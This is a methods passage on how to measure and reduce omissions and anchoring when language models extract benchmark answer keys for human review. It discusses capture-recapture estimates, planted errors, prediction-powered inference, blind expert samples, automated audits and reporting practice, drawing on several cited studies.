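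Here the team could remove the bias by making separate estimates for the main text and the appendices, which gives 40 and 10. Statisticians do the same with a census. After the count, the US Census Bureau runs a separate survey and checks how many of the people in it were also in the census. The National Research Council's *Research and Plans for Coverage Measurement in the 2010 Census* (2007) explains that the survey's address list is compiled independently of the census's, and that statisticians make a separate estimate for each group of people with similar chances of being missed. The Council still expects the method to underestimate how many people both the census and the survey missed, because those chances vary somewhat within any group.

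The census also shows that a narrow margin of error can be misleading. In 2000, the follow-up survey covered 300,000 households. According to the National Research Council's *The 2000 Census* (2004), the first results implied an undercount of 1.2%, with a standard error of only 0.14 points. Two years later, a reanalysis changed this to an overcount of 0.5%, a shift of twelve standard errors. The planners had not anticipated how many people would be counted twice. The Bureau decided not to adjust its population figures, partly because it was unsure how much to allow for people whom both counts tend to miss.

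A second model is a poor substitute for the blind expert, because models tend to make the same mistakes and two models that read the same filtered documents can't list anything from the discarded ones. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by language models, on 316 records that belonged in a review. Seven of these records were each included by only one set, and in every case it was a human one. The 316 records exclude any relevant record that every screening process missed, so the study can't be used to count those.

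With three or more lists, a team can use the statistician Anne Chao's estimator, which is based on how many items appear on exactly one list and how many on exactly two. Many items on only one list suggest that many more are on none. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) found that, in simulated document reviews, the estimator worked well for deciding when to stop reading. But it uses only items that at least one reader found, so it can't account for a type of finding that every reader overlooks.

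Evidence that both the extractor and the expert tend to miss nearly always makes the extractor look better than it is. An estimated recall of 85% is therefore probably a little too high, even when the expert worked without seeing the extractor's output.

### Planted errors and deletions

A team can also measure how well its reviewers notice mistakes by planting some on purpose. Before the review, someone changes a number in some correct rows and removes other correct rows, keeping a record of both. After the review, the team counts how many of the changed numbers the reviewers corrected and how many of the removed findings they restored. It then corrects any planted errors the reviewers missed, so that they don't end up in the answer key.

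The deletions also give an estimate of what was missing to begin with. If reviewers restore a share $d$ of the planted deletions and add $a$ findings that the extractor really missed, then

$$\text{findings missing before review} \approx \frac{a}{d}.$$

In the invented example, the reviewers added 8 of the 80 findings the model had missed. Suppose the team had also deleted 40 true rows and the reviewers had restored 4 of them, or 10%. The team would then estimate that the model had missed 8/0.10 = 80 findings, which is correct, and would know that about 72 were still missing.

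The estimate is very rough, though, because it rests on only 4 restored rows. The 95% interval for the reviewers' true restoration rate is about 3% to 24%, so the number missing could be from 34 to nearly 290. A rate this low is mainly useful as a sign that reviewers are adding very little of what is missing.

The larger problem is that planted deletions are probably easier to notice than real omissions. The team can only delete findings that the extractor found, which are likely to be easier for people to find too. In Levy and colleagues' study of hospital notes, clinicians working without marks found more of the terms that the software could recognize than of the ones it couldn't. Suppose 80 findings were missing, and reviewers found 10% of them but restored 20% of the planted deletions. The formula would then estimate that only 40 were missing.

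Planted errors have a similar weakness. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught a far larger share of the simple slips than of the errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot, so a team whose planted errors are all altered digits would probably overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Planting also makes errors more common, and people find rare targets harder to spot, so reviewers may catch a larger share of errors in the test than in ordinary work.

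Deletions are more realistic if the team runs the extractor several times and deletes findings that appeared in only some of the runs, since these are closer to the ones the extractor misses. Real omissions are better still. Once an expert has annotated 20 documents without seeing the extractor's list, the team knows several findings that the extractor missed. It can then give the extractor's list for those documents to other reviewers, as part of their normal work, and count how many of the missed findings they add.

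### Correcting totals with a small expert sample

Researchers often want a figure from a large collection, such as the share of papers that report a side effect, and don't need every label to be right. They can have a model label everything, have experts label a random sample, and use the sample to correct the total. *Prediction-powered inference* is one way to do this. For a simple share or average, it works as follows:

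$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat{y}_j\right)$$

The first part is the average of the model's labels $\hat{y}$ over all $N$ documents. The second is the average difference between the experts' labels $y$ and the model's on the $n$ documents that both labeled.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 papers as reporting a side effect. Experts then check a random 500 of the 10,000 and find that 36% report one, while the model's figure for the same 500 is 31%. The model is 5 points too low on the sample, so adding 5 points to the 30% gives a corrected estimate of 35%.

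If the model and the experts disagree on 9% of the sampled papers, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. With the 500 expert labels alone, the margin would be 4.2 points, and experts would have to label nearly 1,200 papers to match the corrected estimate. The correction reduces the number of expert labels needed because the model is mostly right, and it would help little or not at all if the model often disagreed with the experts.

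*Design-based supervised learning* lets the team send some documents to experts more often than others, for example because the model was unsure about them. It first predicts what an expert would say about each document, from the model's label and other information. It then adjusts the prediction:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the known chance that the team would choose the document for expert review, and $r_i$ is 1 if the team chose it and 0 if not. A chosen document that had a one-in-ten chance represents ten like it, so any error the expert finds there counts ten times.

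Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, using four collections of short texts and labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. For each collection, they estimated how features of a text, such as its length, related to its label. They then measured how close each method's estimates came to those obtained with expert labels for every text.

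On average, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both gave more accurate estimates than the small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so a team with only 50 should probably not rely on either. The comparison also treated the experts' labels as correct. If the experts had seen the model's labels first, the correction would be too small.

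Neither method can repair an answer key with missing findings. Suppose the extractor's list for the 20 documents has 45 rows, 3 of them wrong, and a perfect expert lists all 50 true findings. The extractor has missed 8 findings, and the expert's list is longer by 5, or 0.25 per document. Over 200 documents, this adds 50 to the extractor's 450 rows and gives the correct total of 500. But the team doesn't know what the 80 missing findings are or which documents contain them, so a tested system that reports one of them still gets no credit.

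The same arithmetic could be more useful for correcting systems' scores. A team could score each system on the blind sample twice, once against the extractor's key and once against the expert's, and adjust its full benchmark score by the average difference. In the earlier example where two systems change places, this would lower System A's score and leave System B's about the same. The sample would have to be large enough to distinguish the two systems, and the adjustment would not correct for anything that both the expert and the extractor tend to miss.

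### How Peerify checked its labels

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 800 claims from peer reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences. A reviewer might claim, for example, that a paper lacks an ablation study (a test of what happens when researchers remove part of a system). The tested systems have to classify each claim as supported by the paper, partly supported, not supported or undetermined.

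A small model, Qwen3-4B, extracted the claims from the reviews. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled each claim separately, and a person settled the disagreements. The team made two sets of labels this way, one based on the authors' replies to the reviewers and the other on the papers. In the set based on replies, the models disagreed on 320 of the 800 claims. The person settling these saw both labels, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled.

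To audit the automated labels, two people with computer science training independently labeled 300 of the claims by hand. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.96. Their final labels matched the automated ones on 271 claims, or 90.3%.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues don't report whether these two people could see the automated labels. "Independently" may mean only that they worked separately from each other, which they could have done even if both had started from the same automated suggestions. They do report this for a different check, in which someone reviewed 150 of a model's decisions about whether two claims meant the same thing. That person saw the claims but not the model's verdict.

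A kappa of 0.96 is surprisingly high for this task, since the two models agreed on only 60% of the claims before a person intervened. Detailed guidelines and a practice round may explain it, but the annotators may also have agreed because they saw the same suggestion. The 90.3% figure is good evidence of reliable labels only if they worked without seeing that suggestion.

The audit can also support only one of the two sets of labels. If both sets matched the human labels on 90% of the 300 audited claims, they would agree with each other on at least 240 of those claims, but they agree on only 175 of all 800. The 90.3% probably describes the set based on authors' replies, because the 300 claims came from that set and its mix of labels is much closer to the mix in the audit. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues nevertheless treat the audit as support for both sets.

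Even a fully blind audit of these 300 claims would not detect claims that Qwen3-4B failed to extract. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B found only 58.7% of the claims on a reference list written by another model, although 88.9% of what it extracted was correct. OpenAI's o4-mini found 81.7%. The team chose Qwen3-4B anyway because it is free to run and anyone can reproduce its output. They also accepted the omissions because a missing claim only makes the benchmark smaller, whereas a badly worded one spoils a test question.

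That is a reasonable choice for this benchmark. Each claim is a separate question, so a missing claim doesn't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. That can happen when systems write their own lists of findings and the reference list is missing one. But the benchmark could still be easier or harder than real peer reviews if Qwen3-4B tends to miss a certain kind of claim, such as criticism spread over several sentences. To find out, the team could have people list the claims in a random sample of reviews without seeing the model's output, then compare the claims the model missed with the ones it found.

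## Arranging and reporting the review

A blind sample shows how much an extractor missed, but it corrects the answer key only for the sampled documents. To recover missing findings in all the documents, a team has to change the review, mainly by changing when experts see the model's output.

| What experts see | What they have to read | Errors they tend to catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's list from the start | The cited passages | Wrong items, but few missing ones | Many experiments |
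| The documents first, then the model's output | All the documents, plus any items on which they and the model differ | The model's omissions and their own | A few experiments and one large labeling project |
| Their own draft, then the model's comments on it | All the documents, plus each item the model flags | Vague, duplicate or overloaded items | One project, with no comparison group |
| Only the documents, while someone else (or a model) makes a second blind list and a third person settles the differences | All the documents, twice if both lists come from people | Any error that the two lists don't share | Older experiments on coding, and several benchmarks |

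In the invented example, reviewers who start from the extractor's list read about 225 pages to check its 450 rows. Suppose an expert instead reads all 4,000 pages without the list and records 400 true findings, 340 of which the extractor also found. The two lists together contain 480 of the 500 findings, so recall rises from 84% to 96%. The expert then checks only the 110 rows that only the extractor listed, 30 of which are wrong. Each of the 60 extra findings requires about 64 additional pages of reading.

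The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark was built from eleven documents, few enough that experts could probably read them all blind. A team with 40,000 documents would have to limit blind reading to a sample.

### Experts first, then the model

The language-learning company Duolingo labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, so that, for example, a child character doesn't order a beer. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) started from about 195,000 sentences that people had already labeled, often inconsistently. They wrote more detailed guidelines and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label part of the collection. They then picked sentences to relabel, about twice as many where Claude disagreed with the old labels as where it agreed.

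One trained annotator per language relabeled these sentences without seeing Claude's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless clear evidence contradicted it.

Measured against the final labels, the old human labels had precision above 90% for eight of the nine categories, but recall was often around 50%. The model had applied some of the labels that people missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

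The 50% figure is higher than the share people usually miss. The team chose sentences on which Claude and the old labels disagreed, and the guidelines had changed since those labels were made, so some labels counted as misses were correct under the old rules. Selecting for disagreement also makes shared omissions harder to find. If the old annotators and Claude both overlooked a cue, they agreed, and the sentence was less likely to reach the new annotators.

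Gao and colleagues had no comparison group that saw Claude's labels first, so their project shows that the arrangement is practical but not how much it helps. They report cutting labeling time from about two weeks to three hours, but that was because a model later did the labeling with the improved guidelines.

Chanda and colleagues' experiment with skin conditions is better evidence of what happens when experts see the model's answer second. The physicians changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The researchers could count both kinds of change because they had recorded each physician's first answer, so a benchmark team should keep its experts' first answers too.

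A smaller case shows what can happen when experts choose the order themselves. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built software for checking AI-written explanations of a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. Three models explain each feature, and the software groups the phrases they agree on. An expert compares these explanations with examples of text that activate the feature.

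Three experts tried the software. Two formed their own idea of each feature from the examples before reading the models' consensus. The third read the consensus first. For one feature the consensus was "missing", so this expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate. Later the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to "well explained". The expert reversed two more labels in this way.

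Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring and recommend that software make people look at the evidence first. The advice is sensible, but these reversals only weakly support it. "Citation omitted" fits "missing", so the later label may be correct. The expert's hand-assigned labels also scored slightly better against the team's reference labels (an average F1 of 0.65) than the other two experts' did (0.60 and 0.63), although each expert labeled a different set of features.

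Another expert used the models' consensus more usefully. This expert couldn't find a pattern in the examples for one feature, so they treated the consensus explanation, "careful examination of records", as a possibility and went back to the examples to check it. They rejected the explanation after finding several examples that didn't fit.

### Experts write and the model comments

For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had experts write first. The benchmark tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For its harder part, experts from 12 industries wrote 120 questions about business documents, with 5,414 scoring criteria, about 45 per question.

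A model then checked each criterion for eight faults, such as repeating another criterion, combining two claims or making sense only alongside the original answer. The criterion "States downloads should be blocked", for example, left out which downloads and on which devices. An expert decided whether to keep, reword, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. A different reviewer then reran the model's check. Most sets of criteria needed two or three rounds.

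The model commented only after the experts had written their criteria, so it could not narrow what they thought of. But none of the eight faults is a missing criterion, and none of the five decisions adds one. This arrangement is therefore good for tidying an expert's list but does little to find what is missing from it. In describing the process, Shaik and colleagues don't report how often the experts kept a flagged criterion, which would show how many flags were false alarms.

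People can also anchor on one another, so in supply chain, manufacturing and accounting, the team had experts from one organization write the questions and answers and experts from another write the criteria.

After the expert has finished, a team could also ask the model which criteria the expert forgot. Some evidence suggests the answers would be useful. The easier part of the same benchmark asked about details in files, such as a value in a chart. On Excel files, people scored 45.9% and the three AI systems scored between 61.0% and 72.6%. Shaik and colleagues suggest that the systems scan a file systematically, while people reading it once may miss the relevant detail.

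The comparison is less favorable to AI on Word files, where people scored 78.6% and only Claude Opus 4.7 beat them, with 91.5%. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 68.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that all three systems beat people on every type of file. The people were not specialists, and language models had drafted many of the questions, which may have favored the systems.

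### Two blind readings

Blind work by two people takes a lot of labor when the material is long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed 2,458 labels, each showing whether a research report or a record of an AI coding session met one criterion. Two groups of people labeled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%. The team then rechecked the remaining 236 or so against the evidence.

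The work took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes per item. Reading probably took up much of that time, because the coding records averaged 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). No model took part in the labeling, so nobody could anchor on a model's answer. Rechecking only the disagreements still leaves any mistake that both groups made uncorrected, as it did in Harris and French's study of death certificates.

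Replacing one of the two groups with a model saves about half the reading. Kim and colleagues did this for the reference labels in their DECODE study. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers each labeled 233 features, and the researcher then consulted Claude's reasons before choosing the final label. This took about two minutes per feature, while the experts in the main study spent half a minute to just over a minute on each label. But the researcher judged their own disagreements with Claude, and a third person who didn't know who had chosen each label would have been a fairer judge.

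In the easier part of the Office Comprehension Benchmark, models drafted questions and answers, curators edited them, two annotators judged each question-answer pair separately, and a third settled their disagreements. This should catch wrong answers that one careless annotator would accept, but it doesn't show what the models failed to ask about, because both annotators started from the same questions. To look for such gaps, the team tracked which kinds of content the questions covered and added documents or questions where there were too few.

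Sending people only the doubtful items reduces their work further. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four models rate the follow-up questions that a search engine asks when a query is unclear. People reviewed an item only if the models disagreed or reported low confidence. This cut human effort by 24% to 45% with little loss of quality, measured against labels that people had made before language models were in common use. But no one reviews an item if the models all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and an extractor can't report low confidence in a finding it missed.

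### Remedies that researchers have tested

Many teams don't have the resources for experts to read everything without seeing the model's output, so they will keep having the model extract the evidence first. The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers, but this doesn't seem to help much.

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adapted Choi and colleagues' study of policy interviews to school improvement plans, in which principals set out their goals for the year. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from 12 plans. They worked on some plans unaided, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be skeptical of them because of anchoring.

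| | Unaided | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Analysts' labels that the model had not given | 45% | 31% | 33% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The suggestions raised agreement with the model by roughly 19 points, and the warning reduced that increase by only two points. It also did little to restore the labels that analysts had added when working unaided. Some of the extra agreement may have been justified, but the study had no independent answer key to show which suggestions were right.

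Everyone worked unaided first and with the warning last, so the faster speed in the last column may come from practice alone. Practice or tiredness could also have hidden some benefit of the warning, and six analysts are too few to rule out a modest effect.

An earlier stage of the study supports the same conclusion. Three pairs of analysts listed topics from another 11 plans. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions 8, and the warned pair 11. Seven of the warned pair's topics matched ones on the model's list, more than for either of the other pairs. All six analysts then agreed on a final list of 13 topics, five of which, including attendance and classroom environment, matched nothing on the model's list.

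In Kunar and Watson's experiments, even a strong warning didn't reduce misses when cancers were rare, and findings that the model leaves out are usually even rarer. But a warning takes almost no effort to add and may help reviewers reject wrong rows.

Showing the source before the extract has better support. The physicians in Xu, Hu and colleagues' study of skin conditions deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Putting the source at the top of the screen probably isn't enough, because a reviewer can skip straight to the extract. The form could show a company's table, ask for its 2020 emissions, and reveal the extractor's figure only after the reviewer has entered one.

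That would make the check of each row independent, but reviewers would have to type more. It still wouldn't reveal missing findings, because the form would show only passages that the extractor had cited.

The evidence for choosing skeptical reviewers is weaker. Beck and colleagues found that skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, and researchers can't randomly assign skepticism. A team would do better to test candidates on a few rows with known answers and choose those who make the fewest mistakes, counting both missed errors and rejected correct suggestions.

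### Remedies that still need testing

Showing reviewers extractions from more than one model could help them notice omissions. If one model lists nine findings for a paper and another lists twelve, reviewers have reason to doubt that either list is complete. Kim and colleagues put three models' explanations side by side in DECODE but did not compare this with showing only one. In a related test, physicians made better diagnoses when they saw a traffic-light rating based on three other models' judgments.

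The lay people in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study favored whichever answer came first, so a form should vary the order of the lists. Two lists that agree could also make a reviewer more confident that nothing is missing, even though models tend to overlook the same things.

Another proposal is to have reviewers read the document and list the relevant items themselves before the form shows them the extractor's rows to check. They would search while they were fresh and before seeing the rows could influence what they looked for. If they searched only at the end, they would already have spent hours confirming that the extractor was mostly right.

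A team could easily test this by assigning half of its reviewers to each order and counting the true findings each half added. The main risk is that hurried reviewers would leave the first box empty. Asking for additions from only one randomly chosen section of each document would keep the job small enough to do properly.

An extractor can also be set to include doubtful items so that reviewers can decide on them. Gao and colleagues did this for one label, which covers speakers who eat meat, fish or eggs. Their prompts told the model to apply the label whenever it was unsure, to avoid overlooking relevant sentences. With an early version of the prompts, Claude found 97.5% of the sentences that people had originally given this label, and 92.2% of the sentences it labeled were among them. The team didn't try a neutral prompt, so it's unclear whether the instruction explains the high recall.

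Whether a looser prompt helps depends on how many of the extra rows are correct. Suppose it adds 80 rows to the invented list, half of them correct. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly deletes 3% of correct rows would keep about 39 of the correct rows and let through 16 errors. If only a quarter of the extra rows were correct, the same reviewer would keep about 19 correct rows and let through 24 errors.

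For this reviewer, the extra rows do more good than harm if more than about 29% of them are correct. With rates from the prescribing experiment, the threshold is nearer 45%. The FlowExtract team prefers to list only near-certain items, but for findings from long documents, an extractor that also lists some less certain items seems better, as long as the list is short enough that reviewers keep checking it.

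### Automated audits

Models can also check a benchmark after people have reviewed it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool for benchmarks in which AI systems write and run programs. It gives a model each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software setup together. The model looks for conflicts between them and cites the relevant lines. Each finding comes with ratings of how serious it is and how likely it is to be real, and an expert decides what to do about it.

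The team first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. In two of the tasks, a system that followed the instructions exactly would have failed. The instructions for one specified a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different file. The other required a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the scoring program searched for the drugs' names.

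The audit found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and its authors confirmed all of them, so the tool does find real problems that people had missed. We can't calculate from this result what share of the problems the tool finds, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

BIXBench, a benchmark of tasks in biology, allowed a better test. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks again and revised 17, fixing 24 separate problems. Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on the 50 tasks with five models and compared the findings with the experts' revisions. Together, the models identified 20 of the 24 problems exactly and three more in part. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 exactly. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. (Some of the tool's developers work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, but they report that the experts worked independently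 of BenchGuard.)

The models reported 383 findings in all, including many duplicates and minor points. People needed just under an hour to sort the 272 that didn't match an expert revision, and these contained five additional likely problems.

One finding that matched no revision concerned the unexplained removal of samples. The task was to find all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups, but the reference program first removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not. Tu and colleagues think the experts passed over it because the program's author had a methodological reason for the removal. That reason would not be available to a system being tested.

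Another task asked for the difference between two medians, and the experts added an instruction to give it as a decimal, not a percentage. This change was arguably unnecessary, because the model that scored the answers already accepted both. The comparison still counted the audit as only partly right on this task. Expert revisions are therefore an imperfect standard for judging an audit, although one doubtful case out of 24 doesn't change the overall result.

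This kind of audit has a serious gap when the answer key was extracted from documents by a model. BenchGuard could detect the removed samples because they were mentioned in the program but not in the instructions. If an extractor misses a finding, the question, the key and the scoring program can all omit it and still be consistent with each other. To notice the omission, the auditing model would have to read the source documents again, and it might overlook the same passage. An audit is cheap enough that nearly every benchmark should have one, but it can't replace a blind sample.

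### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can judge an answer key only if its builders describe how they made it, but much of the official guidance concerns a later stage. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, says that its best-practice document on automated evaluation does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. These stages mainly concern people who use a benchmark after someone else has written its key.

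A newer draft, AI 200-2, applies more directly to the builder's work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own evaluations. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft until October 6.

Guidance on reporting scores is also useful by analogy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes general principles for disclosing results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* project lists prompts, model settings and the evaluator's identity among the details that published scores often lack. It takes a blank field to mean that nobody has made a claim about that detail. Similarly, a reader could take a benchmark paper that gives no figure for recall as making no claim about recall.

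In that project, "prompts" means the prompts used to test a system. The extractor's prompts and the other items in this table should be treated the same way. The examples come from the invented project, with a few details added.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Extractor and version | The model's full version name, its settings and the dates on which it ran |
| Prompts and limits | Every prompt in full; a filter discarded 2,000 of 2,200 documents; at most ten findings per document |
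| What reviewers saw | Each row with its quoted passage and a link to the document; reviewers saw the rows before reading the source |
| Reviewers' decisions | Of 450 rows, 422 accepted, none edited and 28 rejected; 8 findings added |
| Time per item | A median of 90 seconds per row, and 40 minutes per document in the blind sample |
| Recall on a blind sample | The extractor listed 34 of the expert's 40 findings in 20 documents, or 85% (95% interval 70% to 94%); none of 60 sampled discards was relevant |
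| Overlap with the tested models | The extractor was not tested, but two of the twelve tested models came from the same company |

Reviewers might have a 94% acceptance rate because the extractor is good or because they stopped checking. The time spent per item helps to distinguish the two. If reviewers spent a median of ten seconds on rows that they could check only by opening a long report, they probably didn't open it.

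A paper should report the number of additions separately. Reporting only "36 changes" in the invented project would hide that 28 of them were rejections. The paper should also state whether reviewers could add anything. Reviewers of the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark could only accept, edit or reject, so a count of zero additions there would give no information about what was missing.

The paper should state whether its recall figure describes the extractor's list or the finished key. In the invented project, the two figures are about the same because reviewers added 8 true findings and deleted 8 other true ones. But if a team used its blind reading to fill gaps, its key would be more complete than the extractor's recall suggests. The paper should also state whether the blind expert had seen any of the extractor's output, which Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues left unclear in *Peerify*.

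Reporting the model version matters partly because companies retire models. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat the step in which Gao and colleagues used it to choose sentences. Builders should publish the extractor's raw output along with the reviewed key, so that others can see what reviewers changed even after the model is retired.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the four models the team tested on those sentences, and it scored best on five of the nine labels. Gao and colleagues disclose this and advise caution in reading its results. A team in that position could also score every model on a random sample that people drew and labeled without the extractor's help. If the extractor's lead shrinks on that sample, part of that lead probably came from how the team built the benchmark.
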